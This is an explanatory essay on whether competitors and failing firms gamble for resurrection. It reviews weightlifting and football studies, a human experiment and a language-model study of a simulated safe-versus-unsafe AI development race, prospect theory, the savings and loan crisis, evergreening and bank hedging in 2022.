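*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies contests in which a failed gamble can leave a player in last place. Each player's score moves randomly, and the player decides when to stop without seeing the others' scores. A player whose score hits zero is bankrupt. With ten players whose scores tend neither to rise nor to fall, some will keep going until they have almost ten times their starting score if only the winner gets a prize. If everyone except the last-placed player gets the same prize, nobody goes beyond about 1.1 times the starting score.

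When scores tend to fall, the average score would be highest if all players stopped immediately. A winner-take-all prize makes them continue anyway, and even a slight downward trend can cause large average losses. Nutz and Zhang show that more equal prizes greatly reduce these losses. But the organiser of an architecture competition, who will build only the best design, should give the whole prize to the winner, because this widens the spread of entries and makes the best one better, even if the average entry gets worse.

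Finally, a bold move helps a laggard only if it can change who is ahead. A laggard that is 10 points behind gains nothing from a last-minute bet that can win at most 8, just as an insolvent firm gains nothing from a bet too small to cover its debts. The gap will also remain if the leader sees the laggard choose a new research path and can follow it in time, because both will then succeed or fail together. Cabral conjectures that a leader who can see the laggard's choice before making its own will tend to pull further ahead, which gives a laggard with a bold plan good reason to keep it secret.

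## Do people who are behind take more risk?

Contest models predict that competitors who are behind will take more risk while they have some hope of catching up, and less once the gap is too large. To test this, researchers need to know how much risk competitors chose as well as how well they did. A football team that loses 4–0 may have attacked recklessly or just played badly. In weightlifting, researchers can separate the two because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it.

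### Weightlifters and the medal places

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters who made 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets three attempts at the snatch, in which the bar goes overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, in which it pauses at the shoulders. The final score is the sum of the lifter's best snatch and best clean and jerk.

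A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point. Lifters succeed in 73% of their first snatches but only 40% of their third, and in only 32% of their final clean and jerks. Genakos and Pagliero note that, for realistic weights, anyone who disliked risk would refuse the gamble of adding more if only the payoff in kilograms mattered. Lifters therefore need another reason to take it, such as the chance of a medal.

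Lifters in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is at least half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place the extra weight shrank, and after seventeenth place there was no significant difference from the leader. The 1.8 kg figure comes from a method that accounts for how earlier lifts affect both a lifter's rank and the next choice of weight. Simpler methods gave an effect of only 0.65 to 0.89 kg for sixth place. Every method produced the same rise and fall, including those that compared each lifter only with themselves at other stages of the same competition, so the pattern is not just a difference between strong and weak athletes.

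Lifters seem to have been responding to prizes. Between neighbouring ranks, announced weight rose most from first to second place (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth (0.24 kg). A leader cannot move up, and a lifter in fourth place is just outside the medals. Attempts also depended on the distance to rivals. Lifters who were close behind the next athlete but well clear of the one below attempted 1.2 kg more than lifters with close rivals on both sides. Lifters who were far behind the next athlete and only just ahead of the one below attempted 1.2 kg less.

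This is good evidence that being slightly behind leads to more risk-taking, but the effect is small. An extra 1.8 kg is little more than 1% of a typical attempt and reduces the chance of success by only about two percentage points. Rank had a much larger effect on performance. At the same weight, lifters were at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, perhaps because leaders feel more pressure. Failure rates alone could therefore make leaders look reckless, even though they chose lighter weights.

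The results are similar for amateur bench pressers who compete without prize money. Nishihata and Otani (2024) analysed 246,521 competition entries in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*. They looked at the nearest rivals above and below each lifter rather than overall rank. Lifters have three attempts and must usually declare their next weight within a minute of the previous attempt, often before they know how their rivals will do.

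Lifters added about 0.45 kg to their second attempt and 0.41 kg to their third for each extra kilogram by which the rival above them was likely to beat their best result so far. The corresponding figures for the rival below were only 0.11 and 0.06 kg. So the chance to overtake someone affected lifters' choices more than the danger of being overtaken.

Trying to overtake also made success less likely, even after Nishihata and Otani adjusted for how heavy the attempt was compared with the lifter's personal best. On the third attempt, lifters trying to pass the rival above succeeded three to four percentage points less often, while those at risk of losing a place succeeded about three points more often. When they simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights, but many also succeeded less often. The pressure therefore seems to help some lifters and hurt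 others.

### Why football may be different

Lifters don't fall behind at random. A lifter may be in sixth place because of an injury or a failed attempt, and statistical methods can only partly separate these causes from the effect of rank. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied a setting in which chance helps separate them. In the late rounds of European club football, two teams play each other twice, once at each ground, and a random draw decides which team plays at home first.

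The home team won the first game 53% of the time and lost it 21% of the time. The draw therefore makes the team that plays away first more likely to be behind after the first game, regardless of which team is better. If teams that are behind take more risk in the second game, this could change who wins overall. An earlier study of the same competitions found that teams playing the second game at home won 55% of the time. But it included rounds in which the rules give the second home game to the stronger team, so those teams may have won more often because they were better.

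In 573 pairs of games played between 1955 and 2009, all with a random draw, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found "negligible risk-taking effects" and no evidence that taking the lead encouraged a team or discouraged its opponent. The random draw makes this a strong test of whether playing at home first matters. It tests risk-taking less directly than weightlifting does, because teams don't announce how much risk they will take and the researchers had to infer it from the matches.

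Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach suggest that the effect is missing in football because risk is shared. A team that sends its defenders forward makes a goal more likely at both ends. They draw on a model by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, in which the laggard gambles and the leader plays safe if the results of their risky strategies are unrelated. If the results are closely related, the leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard, so both take similar risks. Weightlifters can't protect a lead this way, because one athlete's success with a heavy bar does not make another's more likely.

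Some football evidence suggests that teams do take more risk when they are behind. Genakos and Pagliero cite another study, which found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. Coaches may respond to the score during a match even if being behind after the first game has no clear effect on the second. In finance, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach cite a study of mutual funds that compete for new investors. Funds that had done relatively badly by midyear increased the volatility of their investments compared with funds that had done well.

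### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the idea with a game about developing technology. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

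The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned points in every round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback at the end, which wiped out all of their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so the loser kept the points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

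A player who is sure to lose therefore has no reason to choose Safe, but the choice is harder for a player who could win. If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie and can expect about 7 points each when the maximum risk is 90%, or about 61 when it is 10%.

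From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their choices among six simple gambles before the race, a separate measure of their willingness to take risks, did not predict how they played it. Both results contradicted the main predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting any data. They had expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90%, and they had expected willingness to take risks to predict choices in the race.

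Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing the early results. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference, so people did not ignore the risk completely.

The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their original predictions had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's position, the player's own last choice and the rival's last choice. In one version, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When they left out what the player had done in the first round, the result was not significant (a coefficient of −0.238, p =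 0.113).

The estimated effect of position also changes direction depending on what the players have just done. The table shows the sums of the coefficients from the version with the significant result.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

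The p-value of 0.048 applies only to the first row. The other rows combine several uncertain estimates, but they suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to repeat it when ahead than when behind. In a simpler analysis with a single effect of position for all players, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, but this was not significant at the usual level.

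This may be partly because Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so players who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead. That would also explain why winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, and it could hide a tendency for people to take more risk when they fall behind. Adding a player's first choice to the analysis, as a measure of how they generally play, moves the coefficient in the direction this explanation predicts. But a single choice is a weak measure of a person's habits, so the analysis can't settle the matter.

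The rival's last choice was a stronger and more reliable predictor. When a player had last chosen Safe and was roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This effect is hard to separate from the effect of falling behind, because a player can fall behind only if the rival chooses Unsafe more often. But copying a rival is different from taking risks because one is losing, since a leader who copies a trailing rival's Unsafe choices will also take more risk.

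The results therefore do not support the title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates do not show cause and effect. The experiment gives better evidence that people respond to an unsafe rival by acting unsafely too, and weaker evidence that being behind also matters in some situations.

The game also differs from a typical gamble for resurrection because an Unsafe choice always adds 1.5 steps, so it does not make a player's progress less predictable. The player moves faster but risks losing the prize later. This resembles cutting back on safety, except that an accident in the game harms only the player who causes it.

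### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves, and compared the first five rounds of seven models with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

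The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The first row of the table comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's mathematical model, in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. The figures for people start from the second round.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model, successful strategies spread strongly | 99% | 98% | 2% |
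| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp change in the first row, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People changed their behaviour much less than the mathematical model predicts, although a version of the model with more random choices fits them better.

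Pham and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each group of players to see which of five facts, including the rival's last choice and the gap between the players, best predicted the next choice. For people, the rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the statistical model's predictive weight and the gap for only 14%, which fits the earlier finding that people respond more to what a rival does than to being behind. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with 51% for the rival's last choice and 4% for the gap. For GPT-5 nano, the gap mattered most, at 44%, and the rival's last choice accounted for only 4%.

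The effect of being behind on the two OpenAI models is clearer in races with three to five players. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about equally often in both positions, 87% of the time when last and 84% when leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5 nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. As with people, this may be because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead.

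The instructions affected choices far more than position in the race did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. Changing the story around the game, but not the rules, changed its share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. A stronger model might do much better on these questions, but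 the rate of Unsafe choices does not show whether a model has weighed the risks.

We can learn little from these results about how people or companies behave when they are behind. But the results show that language models do not all respond to falling behind in the same way, at least in this game, and that a short description in the prompt can change what the models do.

### Incentives, losses and routine

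So far, the main explanation for risk-taking has been that a competitor who is behind has more to gain than to lose. Psychology offers another explanation, in which people gamble even though they would bear the whole loss themselves. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they hoped to achieve. Nishihata and Otani use this version of the theory's value function:

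v(x) = (x − r)^α if x ≥ r

v(x) = −λ(r − x)^α if x < r

Here x is the result and r is the reference point. The number α is between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The number λ is greater than 1 to represent loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 2, and someone must choose between losing 50 for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of losing nothing. The certain loss has a value of −2√50, or about −14.1. The gamble has a value of 0.6 × (−2√100), or −12. The person prefers the gamble, although it loses 60 on average. If the same amounts were gains, the person would take a certain 50 over a 60% chance of 100. (This leaves out another part of the theory, which concerns how people judge probabilities.)

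The owner of an insolvent bank would have no reason to gamble if they had to pay for any further loss. The person in the prospect theory example has to pay the full 100 if the gamble fails, and gambles anyway. A different reference point might change this person's mind. Someone who had accepted the loss of 50 as the new starting point would see the gamble as a 40% chance of gaining 50 and a 60% chance of losing another 50, and would refuse it.

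The theory's weakness is that it does not specify which reference point people will use. A weightlifter in fourth place who expected a medal may feel behind and take a risk, while one who is pleased to be fourth may worry more about dropping to fifth.

The weightlifting results fit both explanations. Lifters just outside the medal places take more risk, which could be because a medal is valuable or because they are disappointed to be without one. Lifters at lower ranks take less risk, which could be because they have little chance of a medal or because, under prospect theory, a gamble of a given size becomes less attractive to someone already far below the reference point.

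The bench press study does not settle the question either. Nishihata and Otani treat a lifter's current rank as the reference point and consider only moves of one place up or down. The exponent α has no effect on a change of one place, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Their study can therefore test loss aversion, but not whether people seek risk when they are below a reference point. Its results fit loss aversion in one respect, since lifters in danger of losing a place were more likely to succeed.

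In the AI race experiment, players' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. This does not rule out a psychological explanation, because all six gambles used to measure those attitudes paid a positive amount whatever happened. They measured how people choose between gains, and prospect theory predicts that the same people may choose differently when they face losses. A better test would give players the same possible payoffs but change whether they saw them as gains or losses.

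Another theory, threat rigidity, predicts that organisations in trouble will become less adventurous. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, who proposed it in 1981, argued that an organisation under threat tends to consider less information, concentrate decisions among fewer people and fall back on familiar routines. It may therefore miss a bold option worth trying, or reject it without much thought.

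Rigidity differs from discouragement, since a rigid organisation may work as hard as ever on a failing plan. If a realistic way to catch up appears, a laggard that was discouraged only because it could not catch up should become more active, while a rigid organisation might carry on as before.

Sports and laboratory games are poor tests of threat rigidity. A weightlifter or a coach only has to choose one number, and a player in the AI race has only two options. None of them has to persuade a large organisation to change course. Hockey coaches who wait too long to pull the goalkeeper seem to be following a routine, but habit or fear of blame could explain this without threat playing a part.

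Falling back on routine does not always reduce risk, either. A lender that has always financed speculative building projects could remain in great danger by continuing to finance them. To tell whether it was gambling, we would need to know whether it changed its behaviour after getting into trouble.

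## Do failing banks gamble, or do they retrench?

American savings and loan institutions did change what they invested in after they got into trouble. When interest rates surged, they had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old fixed-rate mortgages, and the industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 of these thrifts, with $220 billion in assets, were insolvent, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insured commercial banks but not thrifts at the time.)

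A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the FSLIC, had $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, therefore let most of them stay open and relaxed the rules to make them look healthier.

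Between 1980 and 1982 the regulator cut the capital a thrift needed, meaning the amount by which its assets had to exceed its debts, from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It also encouraged takeovers by changing how buyers accounted for losses. If a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that owed depositors $100,000 and owned a mortgage worth $80,000, the buyer could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982, the buyer could write off that goodwill over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the capital that thrifts reported to the regulator.

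Meanwhile, Congress and several states gave thrifts new freedom to invest. Under a 1982 federal law, they could lend a property developer the full appraised value of a project. Thrifts attracted money by paying above-market interest on insured deposits, and their total assets grew by 56% in three years, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Mortgages fell from 78% of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Some thrifts bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks high-risk loans to property developers probably caused most of the failures after 1982.

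Edward Kane called these institutions zombies. The federal guarantee let them keep borrowing long after they had lost their own capital, and regulators were reluctant to close them because that would have made the losses public. Zombies also hurt healthy rivals, which had to match the zombies' high deposit rates and low loan rates.

### What the crisis cost

Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost of the 1,043 thrifts that the government closed or otherwise dealt with between 1986 and 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this and the thrift industry paid the rest. Some published estimates reached $500 billion, partly because they added decades of interest on the money borrowed for the clean-up. Curry and Shibut point out that adding this interest counts the same cost twice. Similarly, a house bought for $100,000 with a mortgage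 still costs $100,000 in today's money, even if the payments eventually total more than $300,000.

The bill was about six times the estimated cost of closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983, but gambling does not explain the whole difference. Delay alone raised the cost, since a $25 billion shortfall grows to about $43 billion in seven years at 8% interest. Property prices also collapsed in the Southwest, hurting even well-run lenders there.

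Many of the thrifts that took risks were new and had no past losses to recover, so they were not gambling for resurrection. Regulators approved nearly 500 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986, and the rules allowed a new owner to turn $2 million of capital into $1.3 billion of assets within a year. Limited liability encouraged such an owner to take risks from the start.

The industry totals don't show whether insolvent thrifts took more risk than solvent ones either. The assets of insolvent thrifts rose from $220 billion in 1982 to $360 billion in 1984 because the number of insolvent thrifts rose from 415 to 695. Their average size hardly changed, so the increase is not good evidence of reckless growth. The crisis shows that insolvent lenders had the motive and opportunity to gamble and that the industry as a whole moved into riskier assets, but it is weaker evidence of how many insolvent thrifts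 gambled.

### Gambling or looting?

Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, offer a rival explanation for some of the worst losses. Owners may "go broke for profit" by taking out more money than the firm is worth and leaving creditors or the government with its debts. Akerlof and Romer distinguish these owners from those who "go for broke" by gambling on success.

Suppose a thrift lends a developer $100 million for a project that will certainly be worth no more than $70 million. The developer immediately pays $20 million of the loan back to the thrift as fees and advance interest. The thrift reports this as profit, and its owner takes $10 million in dividends. When the developer defaults, the thrift loses at least $10 million on the project, in addition to the $10 million the owner has already taken.

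A gambler would refuse this loan because it cannot save the thrift, but a looter would accept it because the owner gains from the reported profit whether or not the developer repays. Akerlof and Romer argue that many thrifts did not keep proper loan records or check what borrowers told them. An owner betting on the loans' success would have wanted to know which borrowers could repay.

Looting can be profitable even when a thrift is not close to failure, if its owner can take out more than the thrift is worth. Looters and gamblers can both make a thrift grow quickly, pay high interest on deposits and finance speculative buildings, so these signs do not distinguish looting from gambling. Payments to owners and loans to insiders are better evidence of looting, although a gambler may also want to pay dividends before a bet fails.

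The FDIC's history does not divide the losses between looting and gambling. It describes well-publicised fraud by "more than a few" of the new thrift owners but calls many others "just greedy". Some owners may also have done both, drawing large dividends while hoping that the property market would save the firm.

### Hiding a loss without making a new bet

A troubled bank can also evergreen, which means lending more to a borrower who cannot repay, to avoid recording the loss. Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and deposits of 95, and regulators will step in if its capital falls below 3. One borrower owes 10 but can repay only 6. If the bank demands repayment, it must record a loss of 4, and its reported capital falls from 5 to 1.

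Instead, the bank lends this borrower another 0.5, which the borrower uses to pay the year's interest. The books now show a loan of 10.5 in good standing and 0.5 of income, so reported capital rises to 5.5. True capital is still 1, because the borrower can still repay only 6. The bank has gained time, but it has not made a bet that could restore its capital, and the range of possible outcomes need not be wider than before.

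In the best-known case, Japan in the 1990s, property and share prices collapsed and left many banks with large losses that they did not want to record. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in a 2005 study that firms in poor financial condition were more likely to receive additional bank credit. This was most common at banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum, as we would expect if the banks were trying to avoid recording losses.

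In 2008, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap studied how evergreening affected other companies. They called the insolvent borrowers "zombies", a word Kane had used for the lenders. In industries with many zombie borrowers, healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people. Evergreening can therefore do lasting damage even if no bank takes a new risk.

A failing bank may also turn down good loans. *Misdiagnosing Bank Capital Problems* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2021) attributes this to regulators letting banks value old loans above their market value. Suppose a bank has financed a property loan with 90% deposits and 10% capital, and the property then falls in value by 5%. The loan can now safely support deposits of at most 85.5% of its value, even if the loan itself is still worth as much as before. A bank without deposit insurance would have to raise 45% more capital or sell about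 31% of its loans.

An insured bank whose regulator ignores a fall in the value of an old loan can keep that loan without raising capital. A new loan of the same value would need more capital, so the bank may prefer the old one even when the new one is a better investment.

The old loan has become riskier, however, because a smaller fall in property prices would now make the borrower default. A bank that keeps the loan therefore has more risk than if it sold it. Evergreening can also become gambling if the bank keeps the loan hoping that property prices will recover. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the bank wanted the chance of a recovery or only wanted to avoid recording the loss.

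Ben-David and colleagues describe two European studies in which it is hard to judge whether failing banks gamble or retrench. One covered Italian banks whose profits had fallen sharply. About a third recovered, and those banks had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers. This suggests that continuing to support weak borrowers delays recovery, but banks with fewer weak borrowers may have found it easier both to cut them off and to recover.

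The other study found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other large borrowers after financial markets seized up in August 2007. The refinancing could have been evergreening, a gamble on the owners' businesses, or a way to loot the banks. The table shows how a bank's accounts might differ under each strategy.

| Strategy | New lending | How the bank or its owner hopes to gain |
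|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Shifts towards riskier assets | A large profit restores the bank's capital |
| Looting | Goes wherever it produces quick reported profits or helps insiders | The owner takes money out before the bank fails |
| Evergreening | Goes to existing borrowers who cannot repay | The bank stays open because it has not recorded the loss |
| Retrenchment | Shrinks, especially in riskier assets | The bank needs less capital and is less likely to fail |

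### Did banks gamble on interest rates in 2022?

The fastest rise in American interest rates for decades gave researchers a recent case to study. When rates rise, existing fixed-rate bonds and loans lose value. A bank can protect itself with a hedge such as an interest-rate swap, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that moves with the market. The swap gains value when rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on the bank's bonds and loans.

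In *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks* (2023), Jiang, Matvos and colleagues examined the swaps of 1,288 banks, which held about 94% of all American bank assets. They also looked for other hedges in the company reports of 240 listed banks. At the end of 2021, before rates rose, only 296 of the 1,288 banks reported using swaps, and swaps covered 6% of all bank assets.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, cut the share of its securities that it hedged against rising interest rates from about 12% at the end of 2021 to 0.4% a year later. The duration of its assets rose from 3.7 to 5.6, which means that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would reduce their value by about 5.6% instead of 3.7%.

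Jiang and colleagues describe this as "reminiscent of" gambling for resurrection. If rates had fallen, the shareholders would have gained. Rates kept rising, so the bank lost more, and when it failed, the FDIC had to cover losses. Jiang and colleagues also found that banks that relied more on uninsured deposits, which customers are quick to withdraw in a crisis, were more likely to reduce their hedges during 2022.

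The evidence for a wider pattern is limited. Only 98 of the listed banks reported information about their hedges. Jiang and colleagues sorted these banks by the change in their hedging. In the bottom quarter, hedges fell by about 3 percentage points as a share of total assets and 30 points as a share of securities, but any group selected for having the largest falls will look dramatic. In the same paper's summary figures, the average share of assets hedged rose from 5.4% to 6.5% during the year across all the listed banks that reported hedging, so if banks were gambling, only a minority were.

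Silicon Valley Bank may have had other reasons to sell its hedges. The hedges had gained value as rates rose, so selling them allowed the bank to report a profit. Its managers may also have believed that rates would soon fall. The hedging figures alone therefore don't establish whether the bank was making a desperate bet or had forecast rates badly.

Deposit insurance does not fully explain how a bank with many uninsured depositors could gamble, since those depositors should worry about losing their money. Bulow and Klemperer's model offers one explanation. If regulators are slow to close an insolvent bank, uninsured depositors may expect to withdraw all their money before it closes. They then have little reason to object to the bank's risks until they suspect that others are about to withdraw.

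Jiang and colleagues later merged their work into a larger study, *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Its June 2025 revision is more cautious about gambling, and uses the words "we speculate" for the claim that some vulnerable banks were doing it. The two versions also differ on which banks reduced their hedges, and the result depends on how exposure is measured. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that banks whose assets lost the most value from rising rates slightly increased their use of swaps. The 2025 revision measures exposure by the share of long-term securities a bank held, and finds that more exposed banks cut their swaps by more.

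Granja and colleagues have stronger evidence that banks hid losses. Under American accounting rules, a bank that says it will hold a bond to maturity can keep the bond on its books at cost, even if its market value has fallen. During 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category. By the end of 2022 these banks had avoided recording about $175 billion of losses, compared with their total capital of about $1.05 trillion. At more than a tenth of them, the hidden losses exceeded half their capital.

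Over 10% of banks that got more than half their funding from uninsured deposits reclassified securities, compared with only 1% of those that got less than a fifth. Like evergreening, reclassifying leaves the bank's actual assets and risks unchanged, but it can make gambling easier because a bank that reports healthy capital faces less pressure to raise more or reduce its risk.

### The average distressed bank retrenches

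The best evidence against widespread gambling comes from Ben-David and colleagues' study of American commercial banks. It uses quarterly data on 15,915 banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. Both periods include a banking crisis, so many of the banks were in serious trouble.

Ben-David and colleagues count a bank as distressed if it is in the worst tenth of banks on two measures. One is capital as a share of assets. The other is the Z-score, which shows how far a bank is from running out of capital:

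Z = (average return on assets + capital ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

A bank with a capital ratio of 5%, an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a Z-score of 10, which means its return would have to be 10 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. In the first period, the worst tenth of banks had Z-scores below 17.8, compared with a typical score of 92.7.

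Banks were in distress on both measures in 4.1% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3.1% in the second. Other things being equal, these banks were 21 to 23 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years, when the average failure rate was about 2%. They were also losing about 7% of their capital every quarter, so their capital ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing.

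Outside crisis years, distressed banks raised their capital ratios over the next year by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks. In the first period, they reduced their total assets by 8.3%, their loans by 8.9% and their staff by 7.1%. They cut dividends by 25.5% in the first period and 30.5% in the second, and issued new shares. Deposits shrank by about 9%, and the banks offered slightly lower interest on them, the opposite of what zombie thrifts are supposed to have done.

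Their assets generally became safer too. Earnings became less volatile in both periods, and in the second the banks reduced the assets that regulators classed as risky. Loans to the banks' own executives fell, which is evidence against widespread looting as well as gambling.

Part of the improvement in the risk measures may be automatic, because one terrible quarter can give a bank a very low Z-score and then drop out of the calculation a year later. But this can't explain why banks closed branches or cut dividends. To check whether banks were merely returning to normal, Ben-David and colleagues also compared balance sheets in the second period with each bank's five-year average. They found even larger reductions in debt relative to assets.

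Distressed banks rebuilt their capital more slowly in the worst years of the financial crisis, 2009 to 2011. Those that received government rescue money still raised their capital ratios by about 0.8 points, but the others raised theirs by only about 0.3. The others shrank even faster than distressed banks did in calmer years, so their slow rebuilding isn't evidence that they were gambling. They mostly failed to raise new capital, perhaps because investors expected regulators to close banks that the government had not chosen to support.

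### Did the gamblers disappear from the data?

A bank that gambles and loses may fail before researchers can measure what it did. The main results include only banks that survived for a year after becoming distressed, so the most reckless banks could be missing. Ben-David and colleagues checked this by looking one quarter ahead instead, when fewer banks had failed. The results were noisier but similar.

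Banks that later failed also reduced their assets, deposits and staff, often by more than the survivors did. Their capital ratios fell because they made heavy losses and most did not raise new money. In the first period, they paid higher interest on deposits than distressed banks that survived, which could be a sign of gambling. But they may have had to pay more to stop worried customers from leaving, and they were shrinking at the time.

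Ben-David and colleagues give three reasons why the incentive to gamble may still have an effect. Their results describe the average distressed bank, so some banks may have gambled while most retrenched. The incentive may also have made banks reduce risk by less than they otherwise would have. Banks could also have taken risks that do not show up in their accounts, although Ben-David and colleagues think it unlikely that the average bank did so while cutting every risk measured in the study.

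Most of these banks also still had capital to lose. The average distressed bank reported capital of 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. In the earlier example, the owner with assets of 105 and debts of 100 was attracted to a bet that could change the firm's value by nearly 40%, but a regulated bank would find it hard to make a bet that large. The results are therefore less informative about banks that have lost all their capital.

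The study also leaves out thrifts, the case that made gambling for resurrection famous. It shows that distressed commercial banks usually did not behave as people believe the zombie thrifts did, even during the same years.

Other evidence on financial firms mostly suggests that they, too, retrench after losses. Kirti (2017), in *When gambling for resurrection is too risky*, studied American life insurers during and after the financial crisis. Those with the largest losses reduced their investment risk compared with other insurers, even among assets that regulators treated alike. Kirti suggests that the insurers wanted to protect their franchise value, the profits they could expect from staying in business. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study that found that American banks that lost money when oil prices fell in 2014 cut back as well.

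A 2012 study reached the opposite conclusion, finding that listed American banks tended to make their assets riskier after their share prices slumped. Ben-David and colleagues object that the study did not directly compare distressed banks with others. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether banks became riskier because they were in trouble or because conditions had worsened for every bank.

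### Which banks gamble, and who is watching them?

An insolvent thrift in 1983 and a distressed commercial bank in the same decade both had insured deposits, but they differed in how much their owners still had to lose and how closely regulators watched them.

The thrifts' regulator was badly equipped to notice or stop a gamble. In 1984 its examiners earned an average of $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and many left for better-paid jobs at the thrifts they had examined. The officials who could act on their findings worked for regional institutions that the thrifts owned. Until 1987, examiners could not require a thrift to set aside money for bad loans promptly. When the regional office for part of the Southwest moved from Arkansas to Dallas in 1983, examinations in that region fell by a third and stayed low for two years, while risky lending was booming.

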